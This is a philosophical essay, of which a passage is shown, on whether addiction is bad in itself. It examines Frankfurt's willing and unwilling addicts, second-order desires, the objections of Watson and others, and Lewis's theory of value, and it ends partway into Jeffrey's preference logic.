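# Is addiction bad in itself? Compulsive desire and not wanting to want

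## The question and the terms it needs

Addiction is a condition in which a person keeps going back to a drug or an activity, usually with strong cravings and often with great trouble giving it up. Almost everyone thinks it is bad, but it is harder to say why. The obvious reasons, such as illness, debt and broken families, are effects of some addictions, and a person might escape all of them and still be addicted. One common explanation is that addicts want something they do not want to want. This idea owes much to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who wrote about drug addicts in a 1971 paper on free will. Philosophers still disagree about whether it explains why addiction is bad, and about whether anything else does.

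Two invented cases illustrate the problem. A coffee drinker wakes every morning with a strong craving for coffee, and if she skips her cup she has a headache by noon. She is content with this. The craving is much of the pleasure of the first cup, and she would turn down a pill that removed it. A smoker craves cigarettes about as strongly, but he wishes he didn't want to smoke, and he would take the pill. Suppose that his cigarettes are cheap and do his body no damage. Is either of them badly off because of the craving itself?

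A quick answer is that he is badly off and she is not. Her craving is as strong as his, so if that answer is right, the craving alone cannot be the problem. Others might say that both are badly off and she has failed to notice, or that neither is, and the smoker merely has an unfulfilled wish about himself.

### Craving, dependence and addiction

A craving is a strong, recurring, felt desire for a particular thing. The word often suggests a desire that nobody could resist. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, begin with an alcoholic, apparently quoted by William James, who said he would pass in front of a firing cannon to get at a keg of rum. They describe a polarized debate in which one camp still holds that addicts can do nothing to resist. The philosopher Hanna Pickard, in *Craving for drugs*, rejects the image of irresistible force and argues that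 craving comes in three varieties. It is therefore safer to leave resistance out of the definition. The coffee drinker and the smoker both have cravings, whether or not either could stop.

Dependence is a state in which going without something brings withdrawal or impairment. A coffee drinker's headache is a mild example. In the Philosophy Talk radio interview *What Is Addiction?* (2026), Pickard distinguished physical from psychological dependence. She said physical dependence causes bodily symptoms when a person stops or lowers the dose. She described psychological dependence as vaguer, including fear, unhappiness and obsessive thoughts at the prospect of going without. In her view, physical dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for addiction. A surgical patient may go through withdrawal after weeks on opioids without ever having sought the drug, while a gambler has no drug to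 withdraw from.

Addiction is hard to define. Robert Kelly (2023), in *Towards a Dispositionalist (and Unifying) Account of Addiction*, blames some of the field's stalled debates on researchers who never say what they mean by the word, and *Considering the Definition of Addiction* (2011) leaves open whether any set of necessary and sufficient conditions exists. As a working description, an addiction is a lasting disposition to have strong desires for a drug or an activity, which a person acquires by taking the drug or doing the activity, and on which the person repeatedly acts. Requiring that the disposition be acquired in this way excludes the desire to breathe, which people don't acquire by breathing. The description leaves out harm because including it would settle in advance whether addiction has to be bad.

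This description is loose, and some philosophers will find it too broad. *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind* (2013) contrasts the addict with the enthusiast, whose desire is strong but stays entirely within his control. Its example is an avid golfer, borrowed from Pickard and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Anyone who thinks the golfer is plainly not addicted will want to add a condition about control, but whether to add one is disputed.

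### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire for something other than one's own desires, such as a cigarette, a cup of coffee or a breath of air. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Sider's teaching handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines them similarly, as a desire to do a certain thing and a desire to have such a desire. The smoker wants to smoke, but he also wants not to want to. His desire to smoke is a disavowed desire, meaning one that its owner wishes not to have.

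Disavowal is easy to confuse with having conflicting desires or with believing that acting on a desire is a bad idea. A man who wants a cigarette and also wants to save the money has two conflicting first-order desires, but he may have no view about whether he should be the sort of person who wants cigarettes. A woman can believe that her nightly whisky shortens her life and still be glad that she wants it, as people are sometimes glad to love a dangerous sport.

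The disavowal criterion is the claim that a desire is addictive, or that it is bad, because the person who has it does not want to have it. These are separate claims, since a theory of which desires are addictive need not be a theory of which desires are bad. The blog post *Unhealthful News 212* (2012) explores the criterion mainly as a definition of addiction, with the core "like it a lot, but often wish you could stop liking it". As the post notes, this means that a person with no wish to stop liking something is not addicted to it, however they behave, so the coffee drinker would not be addicted to coffee. According to the post, this fits everyday speech fairly well, but the word "addiction" should perhaps not be tied too tightly to that wish, because some habits that people are content with still look like addictions.

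### What "bad" can mean

People who call addiction bad may mean that it lowers the addict's well-being, or they may mean that the addict does something morally wrong. Either can be true without the other. A man who drinks alone may ruin his own life without wronging anyone, and a man who steals to pay for a drug wrongs the people he robs even if he never suffers for it. Blame also depends on more than the harm done. *Addiction and autonomy* (2023) gives the example of a person who lashes out and grabs someone's arm. If Alzheimer's disease is the cause, most people think blame is inappropriate, though the arm hurts just as much. How far addiction resembles such a disease matters for responsibility, but it has no direct bearing on whether the addict's own life goes badly.

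Another sense of "bad" concerns how a person governs himself. The smoker wants not to be moved by his desire to smoke, but it moves him anyway, and something in how he runs his life seems to have gone wrong even if he harms nobody, including himself. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan writes that on Frankfurt's account an unfree smoker would see her addicted desires as external to herself. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that Frankfurt's addict who struggles against his craving is not morally responsible for his drug use and is also inwardly unfree. Scanlon treats these as answers to separate questions that happen to coincide in this case.

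A defect in self-government does not automatically make a person worse off. Suppose the smoker's harmless cigarettes calm him, and without them he would be anxious and sleep badly. He still does not govern his desire to smoke, yet his life may be going better with it than without it. To conclude from this that the desire is bad for him, we need a further claim, for instance that self-government is itself part of a good life. Much of the disavowal criterion's appeal may come from leaving that claim unstated.

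Whichever sense is meant, a thing can be bad in itself or bad through its effects. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, Zimmerman and Bradley (2025) explain intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", and extrinsic value as any value that is not intrinsic. Pain is the usual example of something bad in itself. Robert Noggle (2016) describes a former neighbor in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation*, a college-educated man with a wife, a young child and a nice home, who went to the county jail for embezzling. He used and dealt OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, at his work-release job, and ended up serving four to twenty years in a prison many miles away, while his family lost the house. Prison and the loss of the house are terrible, but they are not parts of the craving. Another man with the same craving,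 a steady income and a legal supply might keep his freedom and his home.

Something can also be bad in itself without being bad on balance. The coffee drinker's craving might involve a little discomfort before the first cup, which the pleasure of the cup outweighs. So a person can hold that every addiction is bad in one respect and still accept that some addictions are worth having.

### Three readings of the question

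When somebody asks whether addiction is bad by its nature, the question might be about the word. On what can be called the definition reading, badness is part of what "addiction" means, as the death of a spouse is part of what "widow" means. Nick Shackel, a philosopher, raises the possibility in a blog post that asks whether "addict" is a descriptive term, a normative one, or a "thick" one, which mixes description and evaluation so closely that nobody can separate them. Several definitions do build the badness in:

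- Pickard (2026), in *We’re Thinking About Addiction Entirely Wrong*, takes addiction to be drug use that "persists despite evident and severe costs" and so counts profoundly against the person's own good.
- Sinnott-Armstrong and Pickard (2013) define it as a strong, habitual want that seriously weakens a person's control and does serious harm. How much counts as serious depends on what the definition is for.
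- Addiction Ontology (2026), a project that maintains standard definitions for researchers, requires "risk or occurrence of serious net harm".
- Griffiths, as *I Can’t Do without You* quotes him, says that healthy enthusiasms add to life and addictions take away from it.

These writers do not all have the same reason. Addiction Ontology includes harm to limit the class to things that merit a public health response. That is a sensible way to choose cases for a health service, but putting harm in the definition cannot show that anything about craving is bad. Pickard thinks addiction is an entirely evaluative idea, and that one cannot tell whether someone is addicted without talking seriously to that person about what he or she wants from life. The person can still be mistaken or in denial, so on her view the verdict does not rest on the person's word alone. She accepts that someone could take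 as many drugs as an addict does without being addicted. Her example is the guitarist Keith Richards, who took several drugs daily for much of his life and by his own account was at times dependent on heroin.

Usage is less settled than these definitions suggest. In early seventeenth-century Britain, "addiction" could mean a devoted attachment to some pattern of activity, without implying criticism. Bruce Alexander's *Behavioural Addictions* defends a broad traditional concept of addiction and uses Glasser's distinction between "positive" and "negative" addiction. If addiction were bad by definition, "positive addiction" would be a contradiction, but people who use the phrase do not seem to be contradicting themselves.

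On the nature reading, some feature makes a state an addiction, perhaps disavowal or a loss of control, and that feature is bad wherever it occurs, even if the definition of addiction doesn't mention badness. Pain is a rough parallel, since one can identify pain by how it feels and then argue that anything that feels that way is bad. A philosopher who defends this reading has to name the feature and show that it is always bad, either in itself or because of an effect it necessarily has.

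On the association reading, addictions are often bad, and perhaps nearly always bad in the cases that reach a clinic or a courtroom. The reasons vary from case to case, and include a toxic drug, an illegal supply, and a habit that takes up time and money. This is a claim about frequency, so surveys and medical records can provide evidence for or against it. It is the weakest of the three claims, but it could still justify a great deal of worry about heroin.

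A single coherent example of a harmless addiction, even an imaginary one, would refute the definition reading and the nature reading, because both make claims about every possible addiction. The association reading would survive, because "usually" allows exceptions. Conversely, evidence that addictions have ruined many lives could not establish that an addiction must be bad.

In a 2020 online discussion of Savulescu and Foddy's *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, a group of philosophers argued about whether a harmless addiction is possible. Kelly thought it quite obvious that it is, and saw good reason to think that some harmless addictions exist. Phil Reed suspected that "healthy addiction" is "a metaphor more than a coherent concept". Stephen Kershnar could think of no healthy addiction apart from fluke cases, such as that of a heroin addict who misses work on the day a gunman attacks the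 office.

Kelly's most useful argument there is that whether someone is addicted doesn't depend on whether their condition is a disease. Two people could have the same desires, control and brains but belong to species with different evolutionary histories, so that the condition counts as a disease in only one of them. It would be odd to say that only that person is addicted. A similar argument applies to harm, though perhaps with less force. Two people could have the same craving for the same drug, but one lives where it is cheap and legal and the other where it is expensive and illegal. The second may lose everything, yet it seems strange to conclude that only the second is an addict. Pickard could consistently accept that conclusion, because on Pickard's view addiction depends on how drug use affects a person's good.

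To refute the claim, the example must be free of badness in the sense at issue. If somebody claims that the craving is bad in itself, a craving with no bad effects is not enough. An addiction that is merely good on balance is not enough either. The other side must also agree that the example is an addiction. A defender of the definition reading can always say that the coffee drinker is only dependent, or only keen. That reply saves the definition, but one can then drop the word "addiction" and ask whether there is anything bad about an acquired, strong and recurring craving that brings headaches when she ignores it. The smoker's case raises the same question about a craving that the smoker also disavows.

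The main views differ over what, if anything, makes addiction bad. According to the disavowal view, an addictive desire is bad because the person who has it wishes not to. A smoker's craving is therefore bad if he wants to be rid of it, but a coffee drinker's is not if he is content to have it. Savulescu and Foddy hold that addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites, so an addiction may be imprudent but need not be bad. Those who stress impaired control think the problem is the addict's repeated failure to master the desire, whether or not he minds having it. On the harm view, addiction is bad because it harms the addict and other people, and some who hold this view do not call a habit an addiction until it has caused harm.

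## Frankfurt's three addicts

The disavowal view takes its vocabulary from Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Frankfurt wanted to know what separates persons from other creatures, and he used drug addicts only as illustrations. A lecturer at Pomona College introduces the problem through a student's question. If nothing prevents a smoker from smoking, is he free when he lights a cigarette that he wishes he did not want? He is free on one familiar view, that freedom is doing what one wants, but Frankfurt thought this view leaves something out.

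### Desire, will and volition

Frankfurt begins by noting that we learn little from hearing that someone wants to do something. A person can want to do a thing without feeling anything at the thought of it, without knowing that he wants to, or while wanting even more strongly to refrain. First-order desires in this broad sense need not be cravings, and many never lead to action.

Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that leads a person to act, or would if the person acted. Suppose a man firmly decides not to smoke at a party, then smokes because his desire for a cigarette proves stronger. Most of us would say that his will was to abstain, and that it was weak. For Frankfurt, abstaining was only his intention, and his will was to smoke.

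A person can want to have a desire without wanting it to become his will. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what it is like to want the drug. So he has a second-order desire to want it. But he does not want to take it, and he might sensibly lock the drug away before the desire begins.

More often, someone who wants to want a thing also wants that desire to move them to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, a second-order desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will. A man might want his desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him this afternoon. He must already have some desire to work, since otherwise he would have no such desire to be moved by. If he spends the afternoon gossiping, he still wants to work, but he does not have the will he wants.

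Frankfurt holds that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person. He calls a creature with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. On his account, wantons include all non-human animals with desires, very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton can put off a pleasure and reason carefully about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his inclinations is the strongest. Frankfurt admits in a footnote that it is "somewhat arbitrary" to refuse to call a creature a person if it has second-order desires but no second-order volitions.

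### The unwilling addict, the wanton and the willing addict

Frankfurt then imagines two narcotics addicts whose addictions have the same physiological cause. Both inevitably give in to their periodic desires for the drug.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, always without success. He has conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and to refrain from taking it, and he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. Frankfurt says that by taking sides in this way, he makes one desire more truly his own and withdraws himself from the other. He can therefore sensibly say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though that force is literally his own desire.

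The other man is a wanton. He may be just as torn between taking the drug and refraining, and may have to think hard about how to get it, but he has no preference about which desire should move him. Frankfurt does not call him neutral, because that would suggest he had considered both desires and found them equally acceptable. Whichever desire prevails, the other goes unsatisfied, but the wanton has not lost, because he had no stake in the struggle.

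Later in the essay, Frankfurt adds a third man, whose addiction has the same physiological basis and is just as irresistible, but who is delighted with it. If the craving began to fade, this willing addict would do what he could to bring it back. The contented coffee drinker is similar, though her addiction is milder and she may be able to resist it.

Frankfurt judges the three cases by distinguishing acting freely from having a free will. A person acts freely, and of his own free will, if he does what he wants to do because he wants to do it, and the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. His will is free only if he can also make a different desire the one that moves him. Moral responsibility requires that he acted freely, but not that his will was free.

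Frankfurt gives an explicit verdict on responsibility only for the willing addict. Scanlon (2002, *Reasons and Passions*) and Sripada (2017, *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*) both take him to excuse the unwilling addict, while *Compatibilism*, a philosophy course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, leaves this as a question for students. Scanlon and Sripada have the stronger case, since Frankfurt says that responsibility requires acting freely and describes the unwilling addict as moved against his will.

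| | First-order desires | Second-order volition | Acts freely? | Is his will free? | Morally responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | To take the drug, and to refrain | That the desire to refrain should move him | No, he takes it against his will | No, it is not the will he wants | No, by implication |
| Wanton addict | To take the drug, and perhaps to refrain | None | Frankfurt does not say; he does what he most strongly wants, but does not want to be moved by one desire rather than another | No, he lacks a free will "by default" | Frankfurt does not say |
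| Willing addict | To take the drug | That the desire for the drug should move him | Yes | No, the same desire would move him whatever he wanted | He may be |

### Why the willing addict's will is not free

The willing addict has exactly the will he wants, but his will is not free. If he came to want the desire to abstain to move him, he would still take the drug, and would have become the unwilling addict. His craving matches his approval but does not depend on it. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, says that his will reflects his second-order volitions but is not a function of them. We can see the unwilling addict's lack of control because he acts against what he wants, but to see the willing addict's we have to ask what he would do if he changed his mind.

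The willing addict can still be responsible for taking the drug. This follows from an argument Frankfurt had made two years earlier against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. Greenspan explains that Frankfurt's counterexamples involve someone who decides for his own reasons, while other causes, unknown to him, would have produced the same act anyway. In a well-known version reproduced in the MIT handout, Jones has resolved to shoot Smith. Black, who also wants Smith shot, is secretly ready to manipulate Jones if he wavers. Jones shoots Smith without wavering, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but it seems perverse to excuse him for that reason.

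Addiction plays roughly Black's part in the willing addict's case, except that Black stays idle, while the addict's physiological condition produces his craving all along. Frankfurt answers that the desire to take the drug has more than one sufficient cause. It moves the man both because he is addicted and because he wants it to. This requires that his approval help cause the act, which is hard to establish when the craving alone would have been enough. Frankfurt is only "inclined" to understand the case this way, and he says that the man "may" be responsible. He adds in a footnote that if somebody else had deliberately made the man an addict, both of them might be fully responsible for his taking the drug.

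Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, finds an ambiguity in Frankfurt's idea of freedom. Sometimes it requires that a person could have had a different will, and sometimes only that he has the will he wants. The willing addict is unfree by the first standard and free by the second. In 1971 Frankfurt reserves the phrase "freedom of the will" for the first, but Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt later abandons that standard for the second, and doubts that the second is about freedom of the will at all.

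### What the cases leave open

Frankfurt does not define addiction in the essay, but he stipulates that all three men have a physiological condition and always give in to their desire for the drug. The unwilling addict's rejection of his craving does not make him an addict, since without it he would be the wanton, who is also an addict. Anyone who defines addiction by the disavowal criterion therefore has to reject Frankfurt's description of the willing addict.

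Frankfurt also does not say which desires are bad. Second-order volitions express preferences that need not be moral, and a person may form them capriciously and without serious thought. Frankfurt mentions people who are moved by kindness when they intend to be nasty. If such a person wants to be moved by his nastiness but keeps being moved by kindness instead, his desires have the same structure as the unwilling addict's. It would be strange to conclude that his kindness is a bad desire.

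Wanting a desire not to move you is also different from disavowing it, or wishing you didn't have it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him. A monk might want the same of a temptation and yet value having it, because he values resisting it. Conversely, a smoker could wish he had never acquired the desire to smoke and still, since he has it, be content to act on it. The two attitudes are easy to confuse in the unwilling addict because he hates his whole condition and so has both.

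Frankfurt explains why a free will is worth having. Having one satisfies certain desires of the second or a higher order, and lacking one frustrates them. Someone who lacks it may feel estranged from himself, or find himself a helpless bystander to the forces that move him. Scanlon adds that the unwilling addict's inner unfreedom is "bad from his own point of view". This is narrower than saying the craving is bad. The unwilling addict is badly off by the standard of his own preferences about his will. The wanton has no such preferences, so he cannot be badly off by that standard. The willing addict is mostly not badly off by it either, though Frankfurt allows that a person can feel the lack of freedom when he realizes that his will matches his volition only by "a happy chance".

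Scanlon also notices a change over the twenty-five years of Frankfurt's articles on the subject. In his early work, Frankfurt treats the relation between first-order and second-order desires as a test of freedom. In his later work, he examines an attitude he calls wholeheartedness as something desirable in itself, apart from freedom or responsibility. That comes closer to explaining what might be wrong with the unwilling addict's life, but wholeheartedness is a general ideal of psychic health, and many people who have never used drugs also fall short of it.

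### Why should a higher-order desire speak for the person?

On Frankfurt's account, the unwilling addict's craving is an outside force and his desire to abstain is his own because he has a second-order volition in favor of abstaining. But that volition is another desire, and it is unclear why it should count as his own when the craving doesn't. A third-order desire might endorse it, but the same question would arise about that desire, and so on without end.

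Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, and that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep a person from extending it forever. But he thought the series could end without being cut off arbitrarily. When someone identifies himself decisively with one of his first-order desires, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further questions about them.

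In "Free Agency" (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson asked whether one could be a wanton about one's own second-order desires, having them without caring whether they win. If so, adding them to an inner conflict only adds more contenders. Watson thought Frankfurt's appeal to decisive commitment was either lame, because it merely declares that the regress to ever higher orders of desire stops, or an admission that commitment matters rather than the order of a desire. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, makes the same objection and calls Frankfurt's solutions makeshift. Norris complains that Frankfurt never explains what gives a higher-order desire authority over the lower ones if its force comes only from its role in ending the regress.

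Watson instead distinguishes wanting something from valuing it, a distinction he takes from Plato. A mother with a bawling child may have a sudden urge to drown it in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any good in doing so, so there is no value for other considerations to outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends he would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as defining a good and defensible life. An action is unfree when the person's desires move him independently of those values and he is unable to get what he most values.

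Frankfurt's unwilling addict considers his desires and prefers one of them. Watson thinks that people usually start by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and that their preferences about their own desires follow from the answer. The smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke probably has a view about smoking, for instance that it is a waste of time, and wants to be rid of the desire for that reason. If so, his second-order desire is a sign of the conflict between his view of smoking and his desire to smoke, not the source of it. A smoker who held the same view but had never thought about his own desires would have much the same conflict.

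Watson's theory also allows for the coffee drinker. He points out that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them, and that they would be sorry to lose the appetite. His main examples are eating and sex. Hardly anyone would be glad to lose their hunger and live on tasteless capsules. An appetite can come and go regardless of a person's judgment and still have his full approval. So for Watson, as for Frankfurt, an appetite is not a problem just because the person did not choose it.

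A wish to be rid of a desire can come from a doubtful source. Watson describes a person with a puritan upbringing who still feels inhibited about sexual pleasure but judges, on reflection, that it is worth pursuing. Suppose such a person also wished, out of leftover guilt, not to have sexual desires. Frankfurt's theory would seem to favor the wish, at least if the person wanted it to prevail, while Watson would favor the judgment. The Pomona lecturer invites students to look for a case like this, in which someone would be freer acting on a first-order desire than on a second-order one.

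Watson's account has difficulties too, some of which he acknowledges. He concedes in a footnote that the gap between wanting and valuing does not distinguish compulsion from ordinary weakness of will, since a person who eats a second dessert against his better judgment also acts on a desire that his values do not support. He also notes that a strong desire may colour a person's judgment, so that its object seems worthwhile only while the desire lasts. It is unclear which judgment expresses the person's values, though Watson's mention of a cool moment suggests it is the one made after the desire has passed.

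Scanlon doubts that rejecting an attitude is enough to make it foreign. He imagines a man who is sure that his wife's feelings matter but has to remind himself to consider them when he makes plans. She may be grateful for the effort and still reasonably regret that he needs to make it, because his unreflective indifference is a fact about him. Scanlon's examples concern what seems to a person to be a reason for action, and physical craving may be different. But they suggest that the unwilling addict's craving could belong to him in one respect and not in another.

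Frankfurt answered his critics in later essays. On Rostbøll's reading, he conceded in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" that a desire does not have authority just because it is of a higher order. He compared settling on a desire to checking a sum. At some point the person checking accepts the result without reservation because she believes that any further accurate check would confirm it, so stopping there is not arbitrary. A person who decides on a desire in this way makes it fully her own. Rostbøll objects that people can make decisions they do not really stand behind.

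In "The Faintest Passion" Frankfurt replaced decision with satisfaction. A wholehearted person has a higher-order desire that endorses the first-order one, and is satisfied with that endorsement. Being satisfied means having no interest in making changes. It requires no further judgment or desire, so the regress stops. Rostbøll objects that the satisfied person then looks very like the wanton, who also has no interest in changing which desires move him. They still differ, since only the satisfied person has a higher-order desire endorsing the one that moves him. Rostbøll's better point is that we need to know how the person came to be satisfied. A willing addict who approves of his craving because the drug has worn down every other interest would pass Frankfurt's test as easily as one who had thought it over.

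### Sripada's defence of the cases

Sripada returned to the willing and unwilling addicts in 2017 because they are useful for testing theories of moral responsibility. Both men lack control over taking the drug, but only the willing addict expresses himself in taking it. If he is responsible, then responsibility does not depend on control. Koepke's *Responsibility and Addiction* (2022) sets out this argument in detail before attacking it.

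Sripada first tries to make the stipulations believable. Some desires arise spontaneously, and others come from a person's reasoning about what to do. When a spontaneous desire conflicts with that reasoning, a capacity for self-regulation usually holds the desire back. An irresistible desire is too strong for this capacity. Sripada argues that the capacity can fail for a particular desire while everything else works normally. So the willing addict may think clearly about family, friendships and satisfying work, and conclude that the drug matters more to him than any of them. His craving is enough to make him take the drug, but his judgment supports the craving and is also part of the cause.

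Sripada says that control theories imply the willing addict isn't responsible for taking the drug. On the theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for example, a person is responsible only if the process that produced his act would respond to good reasons for doing otherwise in a suitable range of situations. The willing addict's craving would override every such reason. Sripada thinks he is clearly responsible anyway. On Sripada's own view, people are responsible for actions motivated by their deepest cares, and the willing addict cares about the drug.

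Koepke replies that we should not trust our reactions to these cases. Taking a drug is not obviously wrong, so it is unclear what the willing addict is supposed to be responsible for. Readers tend to fill in the details themselves, imagining the willing addict as a partygoer who neglects everyone and the unwilling addict as someone making an admirable effort. To make the comparison fair, Koepke has both men do something David Carr describes in his memoir. Carr left his infant twins in a car in freezing weather while he went into a house for cocaine. Koepke also tried the cases on a university seminar in 2021. Many students agreed with Sripada, but many others thought that both men were blameworthy or that neither was, and their reasons often had nothing to do with whether the addict approved of his craving. A single seminar is weak evidence, but it does show that not everyone shares Sripada's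 verdict.

Koepke's other complaint is about control. People seldom manage temptation by effort alone. They avoid the shop, call a friend, or take a medicine that dulls the craving. If the unwilling addict can do such things and doesn't, he looks blameworthy too. If he can do none of them, even to keep his children safe, it is hard to believe that addiction has left his thinking unaffected, as Sripada supposes. This suggests that when we judge Sripada's willing addict, we are imagining someone who doesn't fit the description, though it doesn't prove that such an addict is impossible.

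Some real addicts fit Frankfurt's types better than others. Koepke thinks addicts have lost some of their control, but that their desires are not irresistible. Koepke's example of a willing addict is Keith Richards, who weighed the harm drugs did to his health and family and judged the experience worth it. Pickard, however, described Richards as a heavy user but not an addict. Carr is harder to place. When he was calm, he could see clearly what counted against using, but when the craving was strong he judged using more favourably, and on the night of the cocaine he persuaded himself that the twins would be safe.

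Sripada's 2016 theory of cares faces a similar difficulty. As McConnell describes it in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, to care about something is to want it for its own sake, judge it good, respond emotionally to how it fares, and feel that losing the care would be a loss. McConnell points out that many people struggling to recover care about being high in this way. One former user said he would still be using if he could do it successfully, and another counted two years on heroin among the best of their life. On Sripada's theory, people who care in this way are responsible for their relapses because the relapses express flawed cares. McConnell finds this hard to accept given how miserable such lives can be, and suggests that responsibility might come in degrees, or that cares that come and go might count for less than stable ones.

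Sripada's theory keeps Frankfurt's idea that some motives express the person better than others, but drops the requirement that the person reflect on them. According to *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, recent theories of the "real self" all do without conscious endorsement or identification. In the abstract of *Demystifying the Deep Self View* (2022), August Gorman defends this approach against the charge that it is mysterious to speak of a mental state as not really one's own. Gorman thinks some of this scepticism comes from failing to take seriously people's reports of feeling alienated from their own desires.

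## The view that addiction is bad because the addict does not want to want

The programmer and investor Paul Graham points out in *The Acceleration of Addictiveness* (2010) that hard liquor, cigarettes, heroin and crack are all concentrated forms of less addictive things. He blames technological progress, which he describes as making things do more of what we want. Progress seems good when we want to want the thing, as with a more efficient solar cell, and bad when it concentrates "something we don't want to want", as in turning opium into heroin. Graham thinks the same process is at work in both cases and the difference is in how people regard their own wanting.

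Graham is writing about technology and does not defend a theory of value, but his remark suggests what might be bad about a very desirable thing. It can't be bad just because people have made it very desirable, since much of improvement consists in making things more desirable. Graham also describes addictive things as ones we like "too much", which could mean too much for our health or our work. On the disavowal criterion, a person likes a thing too much when he likes it more than he wants to.

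Graham includes himself among the addicted. The internet became addictive while he was using it, so he refused to own an iPhone and took up long hikes. Presumably he did not want to lose all interest in the internet, and he says he would rather live in a world with wine than one without. People often object to the strength of a desire rather than to the desire itself, and a sensible version of the criterion has to allow for that. The criterion also doesn't need to treat the desire as irresistible. In "What You (Want to)* Want" (2022), Graham uses drug addicts as his example of people who don't want to want something, and says that they can sometimes make themselves stop wanting it.

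### The gratitude test

People who say they wish they didn't want something don't always mean it. One participant in an online forum discussion of addiction suspected that people with unpopular tastes often claim to be addicted because it makes indulging those tastes more excusable. A man whose family complains about his drinking may find it convenient to say he hates wanting to drink.

Another participant proposed a definition of addiction that would help to expose him. It builds on akrasia, the traditional name for acting against one's own better judgment, which the participant defined as having a first-order preference that conflicts with a second-order preference and usually overrides it. Akrasia is addiction if the person would be grateful to be temporarily and forcibly kept from acting on the first-order preference, and would probably want the thing less afterward.

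Suppose the smoker's sister locks up his cigarettes for a week. If he thanks her and is less eager to smoke afterwards, then by this test he was addicted. The contented coffee drinker would be annoyed if anyone locked up her coffee, and so would the man who only pretends to hate his drinking. The test's main merit is that it can catch this kind of pretence, since it is easier to say you want to stop than to be glad when somebody makes you.

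A definition of addiction should not require that the person want the thing less afterwards. Holton and Berridge note that alcohol and heroin addicts often relapse long after withdrawal is over. If a heroin user spent a month in a locked ward, was grateful for it, and came out wanting heroin as much as ever, such a definition would imply that he had never been addicted. Gratitude is a better sign, though its timing matters, because someone who resents the intervention during withdrawal may be grateful for it a month later.

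One participant in the discussion liked the definition but did not want to define addiction by the result of an experiment. That objection seems right. If a person would be grateful to anyone who stopped him, it is because he already rejects the desire, and the test only reveals this.

### Lewis on desiring to desire

None of this explains why a desire about a desire should make anything bad, but the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value might. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that, for Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it.

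Lewis illustrates the difference between desiring and valuing with an addict who desires his high but does not value it, because he wants to be rid of the desire. The addict may value ordinary sober life, even though it bores him, because he wants to want it. If valuing were only desiring, he would value the drug and not sobriety.

Lewis also wanted to connect value with motivation. Some people see that a thing is good and are not moved by it, which is puzzling if goodness is supposed to matter to us. On Lewis's theory, as Nolan puts it, even if we do not desire the good, we at least want to desire it. This fits the unwilling addict, who still cares about sobriety even when all his other desires are for the drug.

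Lewis's definition is about what is good, so the disavowal view needs a counterpart for what is bad. The obvious counterpart is that to disvalue a thing is to desire not to desire it. The smoker wishes he didn't want to smoke, so he disvalues smoking. If he would still disvalue it under ideal conditions, then smoking is bad, at least for him. Disvaluing a thing is more than failing to value it. A woman who drinks tea every day and has never thought about whether she wants to want it neither values nor disvalues tea.

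However, this argument shows that smoking is bad, whereas the disavowal view is that the craving is bad. To show that, we have to apply Lewis's definition again, this time to being free of the craving. The smoker would then have to desire to desire to be free of it, and so far we know only that he desires to be free of it. Most unwilling smokers probably meet this stronger condition, since they are glad that they want to quit. But a person who wishes away his sexual desires out of guilt, and also wishes he could stop feeling that way, does not meet it. Alternatively, a defender could add the premise that it is bad for a person to be strongly drawn to something bad. That premise is plausible, but it doesn't follow from Lewis's definition.

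Much in Lewis's theory depends on its ideal conditions, which are conditions of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person imagines fully and vividly what it would be like for the thing in question to be realized. An actual disavowal therefore does not guarantee that a thing is bad, since the person may not have imagined it well enough. A man from a teetotal family might wish he did not enjoy beer only because he has never pictured a life with moderate drinking in it. A thing can also be bad without being disavowed. A smoker may be happy to smoke because he cannot imagine a pleasant morning without a cigarette, and if he could, he might wish that he wanted such a morning.

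Lewis's definition refers to what "we" would value under ideal conditions, but he allows that people may differ in this, and that in the extreme case someone who calls a thing valuable may be speaking only for himself. This fits the disavowal view well, since one person may reject a craving that another is glad of. But it also makes values depend on what people happen to be like. Lewis denied that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but added that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying it. Addiction makes this worry more pressing, because years of using a drug may change what a person is disposed to want to want.

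### Jeffrey's ranking of preferences

A critic might suspect that the smoker's attitudes contradict each other, since he seems both to prefer smoking and not to. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher of probability and decision, gave a way to check in "Preference among Preferences" (1974), which he reprinted with revisions in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). Jeffrey treats "pref" as a connective that joins two sentences and makes a new one. Because the result is itself a sentence, it can stand on either side of another "pref". Write S for "he smokes" and A for "he abstains". The smoker's two attitudes are then:

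- S pref A
- (A pref S) pref (S pref A)

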